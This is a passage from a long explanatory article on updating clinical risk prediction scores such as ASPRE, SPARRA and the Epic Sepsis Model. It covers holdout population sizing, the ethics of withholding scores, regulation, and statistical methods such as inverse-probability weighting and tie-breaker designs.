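Pre-eclampsia is rarer, so the minimum for ASPRE would probably be higher. But the comparison still shows why a team should hold out more than a few hundred people. On the curve from *ASPRE example*, a holdout of 500 women would lead to about 485 more cases than the best size. In a large population, even small improvements in the score justify a larger holdout, and the standard minimum is calculated without population size.

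In a small population, the cost function can give too small a holdout. For a hospital group with 4,000 pregnancies per epoch, the same curve gives a best size of about 900. That is more than a fifth of the women, but only about 21 of them would develop pre-eclampsia. By comparison, the minimum sample for a foot-ulcer model with three parameters includes 27 outcomes. A team in this position should also check the standard minimum and, if the holdout falls short, consider combining it with those of other hospitals.

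Meeting the minimum does not make individual predictions precise. Riley and colleagues propose a way to estimate, before collecting data, how uncertain each person's predicted risk will be. Their calculation starts from

$$\text{var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\,I^{-1}$$

where $\hat\beta$ stands for the model's estimated coefficients and $I$, Fisher's unit information matrix, measures how much an average person's record reveals about them. The team needs to know roughly how the covariates are distributed and how they affect risk, which it usually does when updating an existing score. It can then calculate the interval around each person's prediction at any sample size. The intervals narrow roughly with the square root of $n$, so halving their width takes about four times as many people.

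They applied this to the kidney-injury model with 795 people, well above the minimum of 511. The table shows the average width of the 95% interval around a person's risk and the average chance that the model would put someone on the wrong side of the treatment threshold.

| Ethnicity | Average width of interval | Average chance of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| White | 13 percentage points | 10% |
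| Black | 24 | 13% |
| Hispanic | 29 | 16% |
| Asian | 35 | 19% |
| Everyone | 17 | 11% |

Reducing the average width for Asian patients from 35 points to 13 would take roughly seven times as many people with the same ethnic mix. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* gives another example of how predictions can look stable overall but not within a subgroup. It repeatedly developed a model from samples of 100 simulated people, and the average predicted risk for one subgroup mostly varied between 10% and 30%.

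The holdout cost function can give such groups too little weight because it sums costs across the whole population. Suppose that 1% of the pregnant women in the ASPRE region belong to a group whose risk follows a different pattern. A random holdout of 12,684 would include about 127 of them, of whom only about three would develop pre-eclampsia. The new score could be badly wrong for this group, but the resulting cases would barely change a total of more than 8,000, so minimising the total gives the team little reason to enlarge the holdout. The team could set a minimum number of people to hold out from each group that matters and, as with rare high-risk patients, hold out a higher proportion of the smaller groups.

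In newer guidance, part 2 of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* covers the time until an event, which suits a ten-year score such as QRISK3, and part 3 covers continuous outcomes. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) extends the calculations to incomplete records.

*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes a way to choose the size of a validation study based on the gain in clinical usefulness a team expects from more data, as well as on statistical precision. A team could use it to work out how many people to hold out to test an existing score before deciding whether to refit it.

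## Whether people may be left without a score

The best holdout size minimises total bad outcomes, but it still leaves some people worse off so that others can have a better score. In the ASPRE plan, between 10 and 41 of the 12,684 held-out women (roughly one in 1,300 to one in 300) would develop pre-eclampsia because nobody calculated their scores.

Chislett and colleagues give the fullest account of the ethics. Two of them, Liley and Aslett, helped to develop the holdout method, so they are not neutral, and they argue that holdout populations are generally necessary. But they take the objections seriously, and they reject a holdout outright in one of their two examples. No independent ethicist appears to have published a reply.

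### Harm to a few people or to everyone

A doctor who wants the best for a patient should consider an accurate score if one is available. Chislett and colleagues point out that when every doctor does this, the records become misleading and the next version of the score is worse for everyone. They conclude that the decision belongs to a medical regulator, who is responsible for all patients and should choose whichever option gives the most accurate scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that not using a holdout is often unethical. They say a holdout confines the harm from poor prediction to the people in it, while every alternative spreads that harm across the whole population.

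The invented clinic example supports keeping a holdout. Naive refitting leaves 1,000 high-risk patients untreated in each epoch, while a 10% holdout leaves 200 untreated at the same 40% risk. The held-out patients are therefore no worse off than those whom naive refitting leaves untreated. A team that knows what naive refitting does can hardly call its misleading scores a mistake, which weakens the objection that withholding a score is worse because it is deliberate.

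A stronger objection is that people left without a score may never benefit from the update they make possible. Women held out near the end of an ASPRE epoch will have given birth before the new version comes out, so they benefit only if they become pregnant again. Someone held out of SPARRA for a year will afterwards get scores from the better version, perhaps for a decade. Before anyone is chosen for the holdout, that person would therefore have a selfish reason to accept it, but most of the pregnant women would not.

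Adding up outcomes also sets no limit on the risk to any one person. If every harm in the holdout formula were a hundred times greater, the best holdout size would be the same, so the formula would hold out as many people from a score that predicts deaths as from one that predicts missed appointments. Chislett and colleagues observe that the more a patient risks by having no score, the more everyone else risks from a bad one. They therefore also require that withholding scores not expose anyone to an unacceptable risk, whatever the total harm. They do not say how large a risk is unacceptable, so a team would have to set its own limit before drawing the holdout.

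### Choice, honesty and the consent dilemma

A held-out patient can still have any treatment that a doctor would offer, but loses information and any say in whether a score is used. Chislett and colleagues also see a possible breach of truthfulness. The doctor has no score to withhold, but a patient who knew that the health service could calculate one would reasonably expect to get it.

In the UK, doctors do not need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, and developers do not necessarily need it to train one on health records, although patients can opt out of research use of their data. Chislett and colleagues think that withholding a score, by contrast, may ethically require consent, because it serves other people's interests. But asking for consent makes the sample unrepresentative, and the resulting biased score harms the patients the holdout was supposed to help.

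In the earlier aspirin example, the healthier half of the women have a baseline risk of 12% and the others 24%. The example shows that whether people may be left without a score depends heavily on how a team asks the question.

| How the team forms the holdout | Risk the refit would show |
|---|---|
| Random draw, nobody can leave | 18% |
| Random draw, 2% of the healthier half and 10% of the others opt out | 17.7% |
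| Random draw, 10% of the healthier half and 50% of the others opt out | 16.3% |
| Volunteers, three-quarters of them from the healthier half | 15% |

An opt-out gives patients a real choice and, if few people use it, preserves most of the accuracy of a random draw. The team would have to tell patients that some of them will have no score, and give a score to anyone who asks. Before making the draw, it should also exclude people who have already opted out of research, because they would otherwise lose their scores without contributing any data.

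Chislett and colleagues say that a serious risk may be unacceptable even when people consent to it. They also worry that patients might feel pressure to volunteer, either because a doctor wants them to or because they fear that the next version of the score will be inaccurate for people like them if nobody from their group takes part.

Chislett and colleagues warn that holdouts without consent could damage trust in the health system, and they call for more research into what patients and clinicians think. If patients found out later and withdrew their data, future versions of the score would also be worse.

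### Who goes without

A random draw gives everyone the same chance of being held out, but some people have more to lose. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) found that Scottish patients in the most deprived fifth of areas tended to have higher SPARRA scores than those in the least deprived fifth, although they were younger on average. If practices help high scorers most, patients in deprived areas lose more on average when they are held out. They also have more to gain from an accurate new version.

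Holding out whole practices has a moral advantage because no doctor has to treat two patients in the same waiting room differently. Chislett and colleagues think this may offer an extra safeguard, but they recognise that it creates a "postcode lottery", in which care depends on where someone lives. Random selection could also, by chance, pick too many urban practices and place more of the burden on deprived patients. In Thoma and colleagues' data, 96.5% of people in the most deprived fifth had urban postcodes, compared with 83.3% of the whole population. Selecting separately from urban and rural practices, and from richer and poorer areas, would prevent this imbalance.

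Refitting without a holdout can also be unfair. Thoma and colleagues found that SPARRA was well calibrated across groups, but the share of low scorers who later had an emergency admission varied widely from group to group. They regard these missed cases as more worrying than false alarms, because the patients may have gone without help. A naive refit would add to the missed cases, mostly in groups whose doctors had responded best to the old score.

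### When nobody knows whether the score helps

Doctors usually justify randomising patients by equipoise, real uncertainty about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues accept that equipoise is normally absent when a holdout population is used. If the score is known to help, doctors who withhold it are knowingly giving those patients the worse option, and if it does not help, there is no reason to use it. In their view, equipoise can exist only when a score is new.

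They reply that a holdout has a different purpose from a trial. Researchers run a trial to gain knowledge, comparing a new treatment with existing care that stays much the same. A team keeps a holdout to preserve a benefit that drift would otherwise gradually reduce.

A holdout can sometimes be justified without conceding that it deprives people of a benefit, because many scores have been in use for years without anyone establishing whether they help. In the PRISM trial, for instance, emergency admissions rose slightly when a score was introduced. A score that helped at launch may also have drifted so far that it now adds nothing to a doctor's own judgement. In both situations there is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about whether the score helps, and a first holdout can measure the score's effect while supplying training data. If it shows a clear benefit, the team can no longer use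 equipoise to justify the next holdout and has to rely on the benefit to future patients.

### Research or routine maintenance

Several regulations and guidelines allow research without individual consent. The US Common Rule lets an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, the research poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 guideline on cluster randomised trials, sets a similar test of risk and feasibility, and adds that a manager who lets a hospital join a trial has not consented on behalf of its patients. The EU's clinical trials regulation lets researchers running some low-risk cluster trials of licensed medicines include patients who have been informed and do not object. That provision is a precedent for an opt-out, though it does not cover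 risk scores.

A SPARRA holdout might well pass the Common Rule's test. Using only volunteers would bias the results, which is a good argument that the work is impracticable with consent, and the added risk is probably small. ASPRE is a harder case because a board might accept an extra risk of one in 1,300 as minimal but reject one in 300, and it is unclear from the existing estimates which figure is closer to the true risk.

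These tests apply only to research, which the Common Rule defines as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A team that holds people out only to maintain its own score could argue that its work is not research. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement* shows how far this argument can go.

The trial took place in two emergency departments in the San Diego area between December 2024 and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors to get either rapid feedback from a language model on their sepsis care or the usual feedback. A committee classed the work as quality improvement and exempted it from ethics approval and informed consent. The researchers registered the trial only afterwards, when the journal's editors asked them to.

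This is a weak precedent for a holdout because the doctors in the control group missed some feedback on their performance, whereas a holdout withholds information about a patient who needs a decision now. The PRISM trial is closer, since patients were included because their practices volunteered, but those practices were waiting for a score that none of them had yet used. British teams may also find it harder to avoid review. The Health Research Authority states in its guide to defining research that research may involve randomisation but audit and service evaluation do not. Chislett and colleagues ask for robust study protocols and for patients and clinicians to be involved, and an ethics committee is well placed to check both.

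### SPARRA and the Epic Sepsis Model

Chislett and colleagues apply their principles to two scores and consider that a holdout could be acceptable for one of them, SPARRA. An emergency admission within the next year has many causes, the score is only a small part of what a doctor considers, and any harm from withholding it is likely to be slight and slow to appear. The whole population would gain from more accurate scores.

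This judgement is reasonable, but nobody has measured the harm. Thoma and colleagues report that general practitioners have received incentives to review patients with SPARRA scores of 40 to 60, to find people they did not already know were at high risk. Doctors will usually look after their best-known frail patients even without a score, so a holdout would mainly harm the patients whom only the score would have brought to their attention.

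The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff if the risk is high. Chislett and colleagues say a holdout for this model would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent. The danger is immediate, treatment within minutes may save a life, and the patients are too ill to consent freely.

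Their verdict assumes that the alerts work. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, more than half of US hospitals use the model, but it does worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis patients. An alert could most obviously have helped sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, but the model identified only 183 of them, or about one in every 210 stays.

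Later evaluations are no more encouraging. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, version 1 of the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines 22 studies of several Epic tools. According to TechTarget, the review found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

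Even so, sepsis alerts in general may save lives. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. The association may not be causal, and the studies covered different systems. But suppose an alert did cut deaths by 19%, and that 7% of patients had sepsis, 20% of whom would die without the alert. A holdout of 10,000 hospital stays would then lead to about 27 extra deaths.

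If sepsis alerts help patients, withholding them does harm that no hospital could justify for the sake of a better refit. If the alerts change nothing, withholding them does no harm, but they also have not distorted the records, so the hospital can refit on current data and hardly needs a holdout. A hospital with a weak sepsis model first needs a trial to find out whether the alerts help. While that is genuinely uncertain, Chislett and colleagues' objection has much less force.

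### What regulators require

None of the main rules requires a holdout population. The table shows how they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Treatment of naive refitting |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on predetermined change control plans | Final, not binding | Permits it, and permits a holdout |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Demands protection if a system keeps learning; unclear for occasional refits |
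| EU and British medical device rules | In force | Ignore it, but may require approval of the change |
| TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline | Voluntary | Ignores it, but asks authors to report treatments and updates |

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future updates approved in advance, so that it does not need a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final guidance covers all AI-enabled device software, not only machine learning.

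The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists what the development method should cover, including representative data, separate test sets from several sites, steps to reduce bias, triggers for retraining and controls on overfitting. A naive refit could meet all of these criteria. Its training data represent current patients, and a test set from the same months has the same bias as the training data. The example protocol in the FDA's full text has headings for data management, re-training, performance evaluation and update procedures, but none for a device's effect on its own training data. A manufacturer could include a holdout in the data management plan, but would have to do so unprompted.

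The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to reduce as far as possible the risk of biased outputs influencing future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". A holdout would be one such measure, but the Act does not specify any.

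Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret this duty as applying to online learning, in which a model updates continuously on new data. They contrast it with offline learning, in which a model is trained once on a fixed dataset. A score that a team refits every five years fits neither description. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers of offline systems may still have to address feedback loops, because Article 15 also requires appropriate and consistent accuracy throughout a system's life.

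That requirement could work against a good score. A preventive score that works will seem to lose accuracy after launch, and a naive refit will seem to restore it. The Act leaves the choice of accuracy measure to the developer and does not define "consistent", but it does define performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If the documentation states that the purpose is to estimate risk under usual care, a naive refit fails by that standard even if it matches current records well.

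Article 10 of the Act may offer more protection. It requires developers to examine training data for biases likely to affect people's health or safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This requirement is not limited to systems that keep learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also lets other developers and users process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for such biases when strictly necessary, but does not require them to look.

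The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that parts of the Act, possibly including Article 15, need not also apply. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, and a refit with the same covariates and code might not count as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

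The EU's medical device regulation is already in force. If a notified body (an independent assessor) has certified a device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. British rules, which derive from older EU directives, contain similar controls. A reviewer could ask whether the old score had altered the new training data, but neither set of rules requires this. Nor does every update automatically need fresh approval in the EU, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggested. The AI Act will also exempt changes to a continuously learning system from reassessment if the developer planned and documented them at the start.

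TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers about prediction models. Authors who follow it report any treatments patients received, how they handled those treatments in the analysis, and any updates to the model. Those details could help a reader recognise a naive refit, provided the authors also mention that doctors were using the old score when the data were collected.

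## Updating when nobody can be held out

A team cannot always keep a holdout population. An ethics committee may refuse one, as it surely would for a sepsis alert known to save lives, or the health service may have too few patients to make one worthwhile. Once everyone has a score, the team cannot work out baseline risk from the covariates, scores and outcomes alone. It needs further information, such as a record of who got treatment and why, the result of a trial, a fixed rule for treating people, or the old score.

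### Reweighting the untreated patients

An invented example shows how treatment records can help. At their first visit to a clinic, 1,000 patients receive the same risk score. At the second visit, a nurse finds that half of them have high blood pressure, and a doctor then decides who gets a preventive drug. The drug halves any patient's risk. Without it, the risk is 30% for patients with high blood pressure and 10% for the others, or 20% on average.

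| Blood pressure | Drug | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 400 | 60 |
| High | No | 100 | 30 |
| Normal | Yes | 100 | 5 |
| Normal | No | 400 | 40 |

A naive refit gives a risk of 13.5%, from 135 events among the 1,000 patients. Refitting on the 500 patients who did not take the drug gives 14%. This is hardly better, because the doctor gave the drug to most of the patients with high blood pressure.

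Inverse-probability weighting makes each untreated patient also represent similar patients who got the drug. One in five patients with high blood pressure went untreated, so each untreated patient in that group counts five times. Four in five of the other patients went untreated, so each untreated patient in that group counts 1.25 times. After weighting, each group represents 500 patients, with 150 events in the high blood pressure group and 50 in the other. The estimated risk is 200 in 1,000, or 20%, which is the correct untreated risk.

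Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, applied this idea to long-term scores. "Treatment drop-in" means that a patient starts treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. Let $A_k$ be the patient's treatment in year $k$ and $X_k$ the covariates recorded that year. Each patient's weight is then

$$sw = \prod_{k=0}^{K} \frac{P(A_k \mid A_0,\dots,A_{k-1},\,X_0)}{P(A_k \mid A_0,\dots,A_{k-1},\,X_0,\dots,X_k)}$$

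The denominator is the probability of the treatment the patient received, given everything in the record up to that point. The numerator is the same probability given only past treatment and the starting covariates, and it keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. The team fits a regression, called a marginal structural model, to the weighted records, using the starting covariates and the treatment history as inputs. To predict a new patient's untreated risk, the team sets all the treatment terms to zero.

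Sperrin and colleagues compared this with three simpler approaches in a simulation where half the patients were on treatment at each of two time points. The table shows how many patients each model would put above a 40% treatment threshold.

| How the model handled treatment | Patients above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignored it | 2.9% |
| Left out patients who were on treatment at the start | 14.9% |
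| Included treatment at the start as a covariate | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

Only the marginal structural model was well calibrated for patients who never had treatment. The model that ignored treatment would have missed about nine in ten of the patients who qualified, and the other two would have missed nearly half.

The team also used the records of 2,974,812 patients in England, 170,249 of whom started a statin during follow-up. Like QRISK3, one model excluded people already on statins but did not account for later prescriptions. It put 22.6% of patients above the 10% threshold, while the marginal structural model put 26.2% above it, a difference of about 107,000 people.

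Even that may be too few. In the fitted model, statins lowered the odds of a heart attack or stroke by only about 10%, while large trials usually find a bigger benefit. The model did not include cholesterol or smoking, both of which influence whom doctors treat. It also counted everyone who had ever started a statin as still taking it.

### What the records leave out

Weighting requires records of who was treated and of every factor that affected both the decision to treat and the outcome. It also requires both treated and untreated patients at every level of risk.

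That last requirement is hard to meet when doctors follow a score closely. Suppose the doctor had given the drug to 98% of the patients with high blood pressure. Only ten would remain untreated, and each would count 50 times. One more event among those ten would raise the estimate for all 1,000 patients by five percentage points. If the doctor had treated every patient with high blood pressure, there would be no untreated patients with high blood pressure to reweight.

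The most common objection is that doctors act on information that isn't in the record. If nobody had recorded the blood pressures, every patient would appear to have had an even chance of getting the drug. Each untreated patient would count twice, and the estimate would be 14% again.

*Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, a study of prostate cancer in Turin, suggests that this is a real danger. The researchers used the g-formula, which replaces weighting with simulation, to estimate how men would fare if none of them had their prostate removed. They modelled each man's monthly chance of the cancer spreading, or of dying from something else, given his treatment and covariates. They then simulated the same men without surgery and refitted the score to the results.

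In the original records, men who had surgery died of other causes at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.39). Removing the prostate does not prevent deaths from causes such as heart attacks, so surgeons had probably chosen healthier men. The researchers had already adjusted for age, other illnesses and neighbourhood deprivation, but acknowledge that this may not have been enough. As a result, deaths from other causes rose from 11.7% of men in the records to 14.9% in the simulation.

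The correction hardly changed how well the score predicted the spread of the cancer. In the simulated cohort, the original model had an AUROC of 0.83 and the refitted one 0.84. But only 48 of the 709 men had developed metastases, too few to show clearly whether surgery had prevented any.

A team can respond to the objection by working out how much an unrecorded reason could matter. Suppose the clinic has no blood pressure readings but believes that the treated patients would have had between one and two times the risk of the untreated ones without the drug. The whole group's risk without the drug is then between 14% and 21%. That range is enough to show that the group qualifies for treatment if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 20%. With richer records, such as blood pressure readings from earlier years, the team could compare treated and untreated patients who were more alike and justify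 a narrower range.

### Testing a corrected score

Nobody can directly check a prediction of what would have happened without treatment. Sperrin and colleagues tested their statin model on patients who never took statins, and its predictions matched those patients' outcomes almost exactly. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) shows that this kind of test is unreliable. In the clinic, the test would compare the correct prediction of 20% with the 14% event rate among untreated patients, so the correct model would seem to overestimate risk and a model that predicted 14% would seem perfect.

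Keogh and van Geloven instead stop following each patient as soon as their treatment departs from the plan that the prediction assumes. They then give more weight to similar patients who stayed on that plan, and calculate calibration and discrimination from the weighted outcomes. In simulations, this method correctly identified both good and bad models. When they broke one of its assumptions, its results became biased but were still closer to the truth than those of the simpler test in 58 of 64 comparisons.

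They applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The average predicted three-year risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Weighted outcomes were within 6% of both predictions. The model ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant (a c-index of 0.75) but poorly by their risk with one (0.56). The c-index is the equivalent of an AUROC for survival times.

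Such a test can fail for the same reason as the model. Without blood pressure readings, the clinic's weighted test would also give 14%, and the wrong model would pass. Keogh and van Geloven advise testing only treatment plans that enough patients in the data followed. They leave methods for updating a model, such as recalibration, to future work.

### Borrowing the effect of treatment from a trial

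The clinic could do without the missing blood pressures if a trial had already shown that the drug halves risk. It would count each event among treated patients twice, since the drug must have prevented as many events as occurred. The 65 events among treated patients would count as 130, and adding the 70 among untreated patients gives 200 in 1,000, the correct 20%. The clinic would not need to know why the doctor treated some patients and not others.

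Xu and colleagues used outside evidence, such as trial results, in this way to account for statins that patients start after a prediction. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) calls Xu and colleagues' approach pragmatic and promising.

The main risk is that treatment works differently outside the trial. If the clinic's patients often forget to take the drug, it may cut their risk by only a third. About 87 treated patients would then have the event, and counting them twice would give an untreated risk of 24%. The method also needs a trial of the treatment. ASPRE has one for aspirin, but nobody could look up the effect of the varied and partly unrecorded care that follows a SPARRA score.

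### Treatment as a covariate

Many teams would simply add treatment to the model as a covariate. In the clinic, 13% of patients who took the drug had the event, compared with 14% of those who did not. The model would therefore estimate that the drug has almost no effect, and would predict a 14% risk without it.

Adding blood pressure as well would show that the drug halves the risk in each group. But the clinic calculates the score at the first visit, before anyone has measured blood pressure, so it can't use a model that needs the reading.

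Over a longer follow-up, adding later readings to the model can introduce another error. Suppose the drug works by lowering blood pressure. A year later, a treated patient and an untreated patient with the same reading may well have the same risk, so a model that compares them will miss the drug's benefit. Sperrin and colleagues therefore use later readings to calculate the weights but leave them out of the final model.

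In their simulations, including treatment as a covariate worked well only when treatment was randomly assigned, as in a trial. Even then, developers have to keep up with changes in treatment and allow for drugs that help some patients more than others. Most of the better methods need a treatment covariate, but it does not correct for how doctors choose which patients to treat.

### Asking doctors what they would have done

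The methods so far estimate untreated risk. A team that wants baseline risk also needs to know whom doctors would treat if they had no score. Boeken and colleagues suggest asking them before they see it. Nobody has to go without a score:

1. Using current records, the team models the outcome from the covariates, the treatment given and any other reasons for giving it.
2. For a sample of patients, the software hides the score until the doctor has written down what they intend to do. It then shows the score, and the doctor can change the plan.
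3. The team uses the first model to predict what would have happened to each sampled patient under the original plan.
4. It fits the new score to those predictions, using only the covariates.

Suppose that the clinic's doctor, before seeing any scores, would have given the drug to 200 of the patients with high blood pressure and to nobody else. From current records, the clinic knows that the risk is 15% for patients with high blood pressure who take the drug, 30% for those who do not, and 10% for untreated patients with normal blood pressure. The expected number of events is

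$$200 \times 0.15 + 300 \times 0.30 + 500 \times 0.10 = 170$$

so the baseline risk is 17%. In general, if $Z$ stands for the treatment and the reasons for it,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \text{do}(\text{no score})] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z]\,\big|\, X, \text{do}(\text{no score})\big]$$

Boeken and colleagues call $X$ and $Z$ a "domain pivot" because they let a team carry results from one setting to another. They prove that, when nobody can observe outcomes without the score, this transfer works only if the score affects outcomes entirely through what $Z$ records. An unrecorded phone call, prompted by the score, that keeps a patient out of hospital would break that condition. For each patient in the sample, the current records must also include similar patients who received the treatment the doctor intended for that patient.

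Their demonstration uses invented data in which everyone who scores above 50% gets a treatment that removes all risk. The method recovers the baseline risk across the whole range, but the data contain no untreated patients above 50%, so the team had to extend a curve fitted to lower-risk patients. This worked because the true risk followed the same curve, an assumption nobody could check on real records.

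Doctors may also find it hard to say what they would have done without the score. Those who have used it for years may have learned from it, and a plan they write down knowing they are about to see the score may be less careful than a real decision.

The same idea can test a refitted score before release. The team shows the new score to one doctor and records what that doctor would prescribe, while another doctor, who has not seen the score, treats the patient. The team can use the two sets of decisions to estimate whether the new score would lead to more bad outcomes. In the invented data, this method correctly predicted that a naive refit would undo the benefit of the first score.

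Records from before deployment, or from sites that never had the score, could replace the doctors' stated intentions. These records show whom doctors treated without the score, while current records show how treated and untreated patients fare today. Combining the two accounts for drift in patients' risk but not for changes in usual care. It is still better than adding old outcomes to the training data, which, as Liley and colleagues point out, would make it hard to tell drift from the score's own effects.

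Another approach requires only the overall change in how often doctors treat. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) builds on "incremental interventions", in which every patient's odds of treatment change by a chosen factor. In the earlier aspirin example, the score raised the share of women taking aspirin from one in five to nine in ten, which multiplied the odds by 36. A team could estimate the women's risk with their odds of treatment divided by 36. Where doctors treat everyone, dividing the odds changes nothing, so the method does not require guessing what would happen to those patients without treatment, but it also cannot correct their risk.

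### Treating by rule

A team could keep doctors' unrecorded reasons from affecting the intervention by having a written rule determine it instead. Liley and colleagues describe a scheme that does this while the score stays fixed. At the end of each epoch, the team relates outcomes to the covariates' values after the intervention, then adjusts the rule to prevent as many events as the budget allows.

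This solves the earlier problem of the drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. If the rule stops the drug for everyone who scores above 20%, the team records those patients as not taking it, and the refit attributes their good outcomes to being off the drug. But if no high-risk patients still take the drug, the team cannot learn whether it is still as dangerous for them.

The scheme also assumes that a given covariate value carries the same risk whether it occurs naturally or results from an intervention. Someone whose blood pressure has come down from 160 to 130 with tablets may not have the same risk as someone who has always been at 130. Liley and colleagues leave open the problem of interventions that affect something unrecorded. They also warn that a fixed rule might bring the procedure under medical device regulation.

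Above all, doctors must follow the rule, and for many scores they can't be expected to. For example, Liley and colleagues insist in their 2024 paper on SPARRA that medical professionals and patients must decide on interventions together.

### Leaving borderline cases to chance

A strict rule produces no untreated patients above the threshold and no treated patients below it. A team can create some of both by randomly assigning treatment to patients close to the threshold, for whom the choice matters least. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design.

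In the earlier cost example, an event costs 100 units, treatment costs 10 and halves the risk, and the best threshold for treating is a 20% risk. Withholding treatment from someone whose risk is 40% wastes 10 units. For someone whose risk is between 18% and 22%, the wrong choice wastes at most one unit.

Suppose 2,000 patients score between 18% and 22%, and a random half of them get treatment. Of the treated patients, 130 have the event, compared with 260 of the untreated ones. The team now knows that treatment still halves the risk, and that patients who score about 20% have an untreated risk of 26%. It can also apply that halving to higher scores. If everyone who scores 40% gets treatment and 26% of them have the event, their untreated risk should be about 52%. Patients below the band get no treatment, so their outcomes need no correction.

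The weak point is extrapolating from borderline patients to the sickest ones. If treatment prevented only a quarter of events among patients who score 40%, their untreated risk would be about 35%, not 52%. Drift also makes the coin toss more harmful than the team expected, because each untreated patient loses three units at a true risk of 26%.

Randomising treatment takes the decision away from the doctor. The team could instead randomise the alert, and the doctor could still treat a patient without one. Comparing outcomes would show the effect of the alert, and patients without it would show baseline risk near the threshold. Those patients are technically a small holdout population, but an ethics committee might accept this design more readily because there is real doubt about whether they need treatment. No published refit of a clinical score seems to have used this design, and it would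 not suit a score without a clear threshold.

### Adding the new score to the old one

A naive refit correctly estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the old score, but it becomes misleading if it replaces that score. In the preprint of their paper on model updating, Liley and colleagues propose keeping both scores, which they call successive adjuvancy. Doctors first act on the old score, then look at the new one and decide whether to do more.

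For the patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and whose doctor treats anyone above 20%, naive refitting made the score alternate between 50% and 10%, so the doctor alternated between treating and not treating. With successive adjuvancy, the first score stays at 50%, so the doctor treats the patient. The second score is 10%, so the doctor adds no further treatment.

Another patient's risk falls from 60% to 30% with the first treatment. The second score is 30%, still above the threshold, so the doctor adds regular home visits, which lower the risk to 15%. A third score would be 15%, and the doctor would add nothing more. Liley and colleagues compare this to boosting, a machine-learning technique in which each new model is trained to correct the errors of earlier ones.

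In a simplified setting where risk and care change gradually enough, everyone's risk provably moves towards the level at which doctors see no reason to add or remove care. Doctors withdraw care from patients below that level, so the safest patients' risk rises. For some plausible responses by doctors, the scores behave chaotically and never settle.

Bringing everyone to the same risk may not be a good use of money. A health service might spend a great deal on a few patients whose risk barely responds, and the scheme sets no limit on total spending. The scheme also assumes that doctors can keep adding interventions of the same kind, but a second course of aspirin would not halve the risk again. Doctors would also have to consult every score in the right order, and there would be six by the fifth update.

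More seriously, the theory assumes no drift. Suppose a new vaccine lowers the first patient's untreated risk from 50% to 10%. The old score still shows 50%, so the doctor continues the treatment. The new score shows that little risk remains, but it doesn't show that the patient no longer needs treatment.

### The SPARRA update

Scotland's SPARRA score is the best-documented case of a team facing this choice. Version 3, from 2012, was fitted when earlier versions covered less than 30% of the population, so it roughly estimated baseline risk. The version 4 team had no holdout population, so it started from a naive refit.

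The team trained version 4 on 12.9 million snapshots of 4.8 million people, taken on three dates in 2016 and 2017. In about 9% of the snapshots, the person had an emergency admission or died within a year. Version 4 combines several machine-learning models and groups prescriptions and diagnoses that tend to occur together. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.389, compared with 0.357 for version 3. The team calculated that if a fifth of emergency admissions are avoidable, doctors using version 4 could prevent 3,000 of them by intervening with about 1,500 fewer patients than with version 3.

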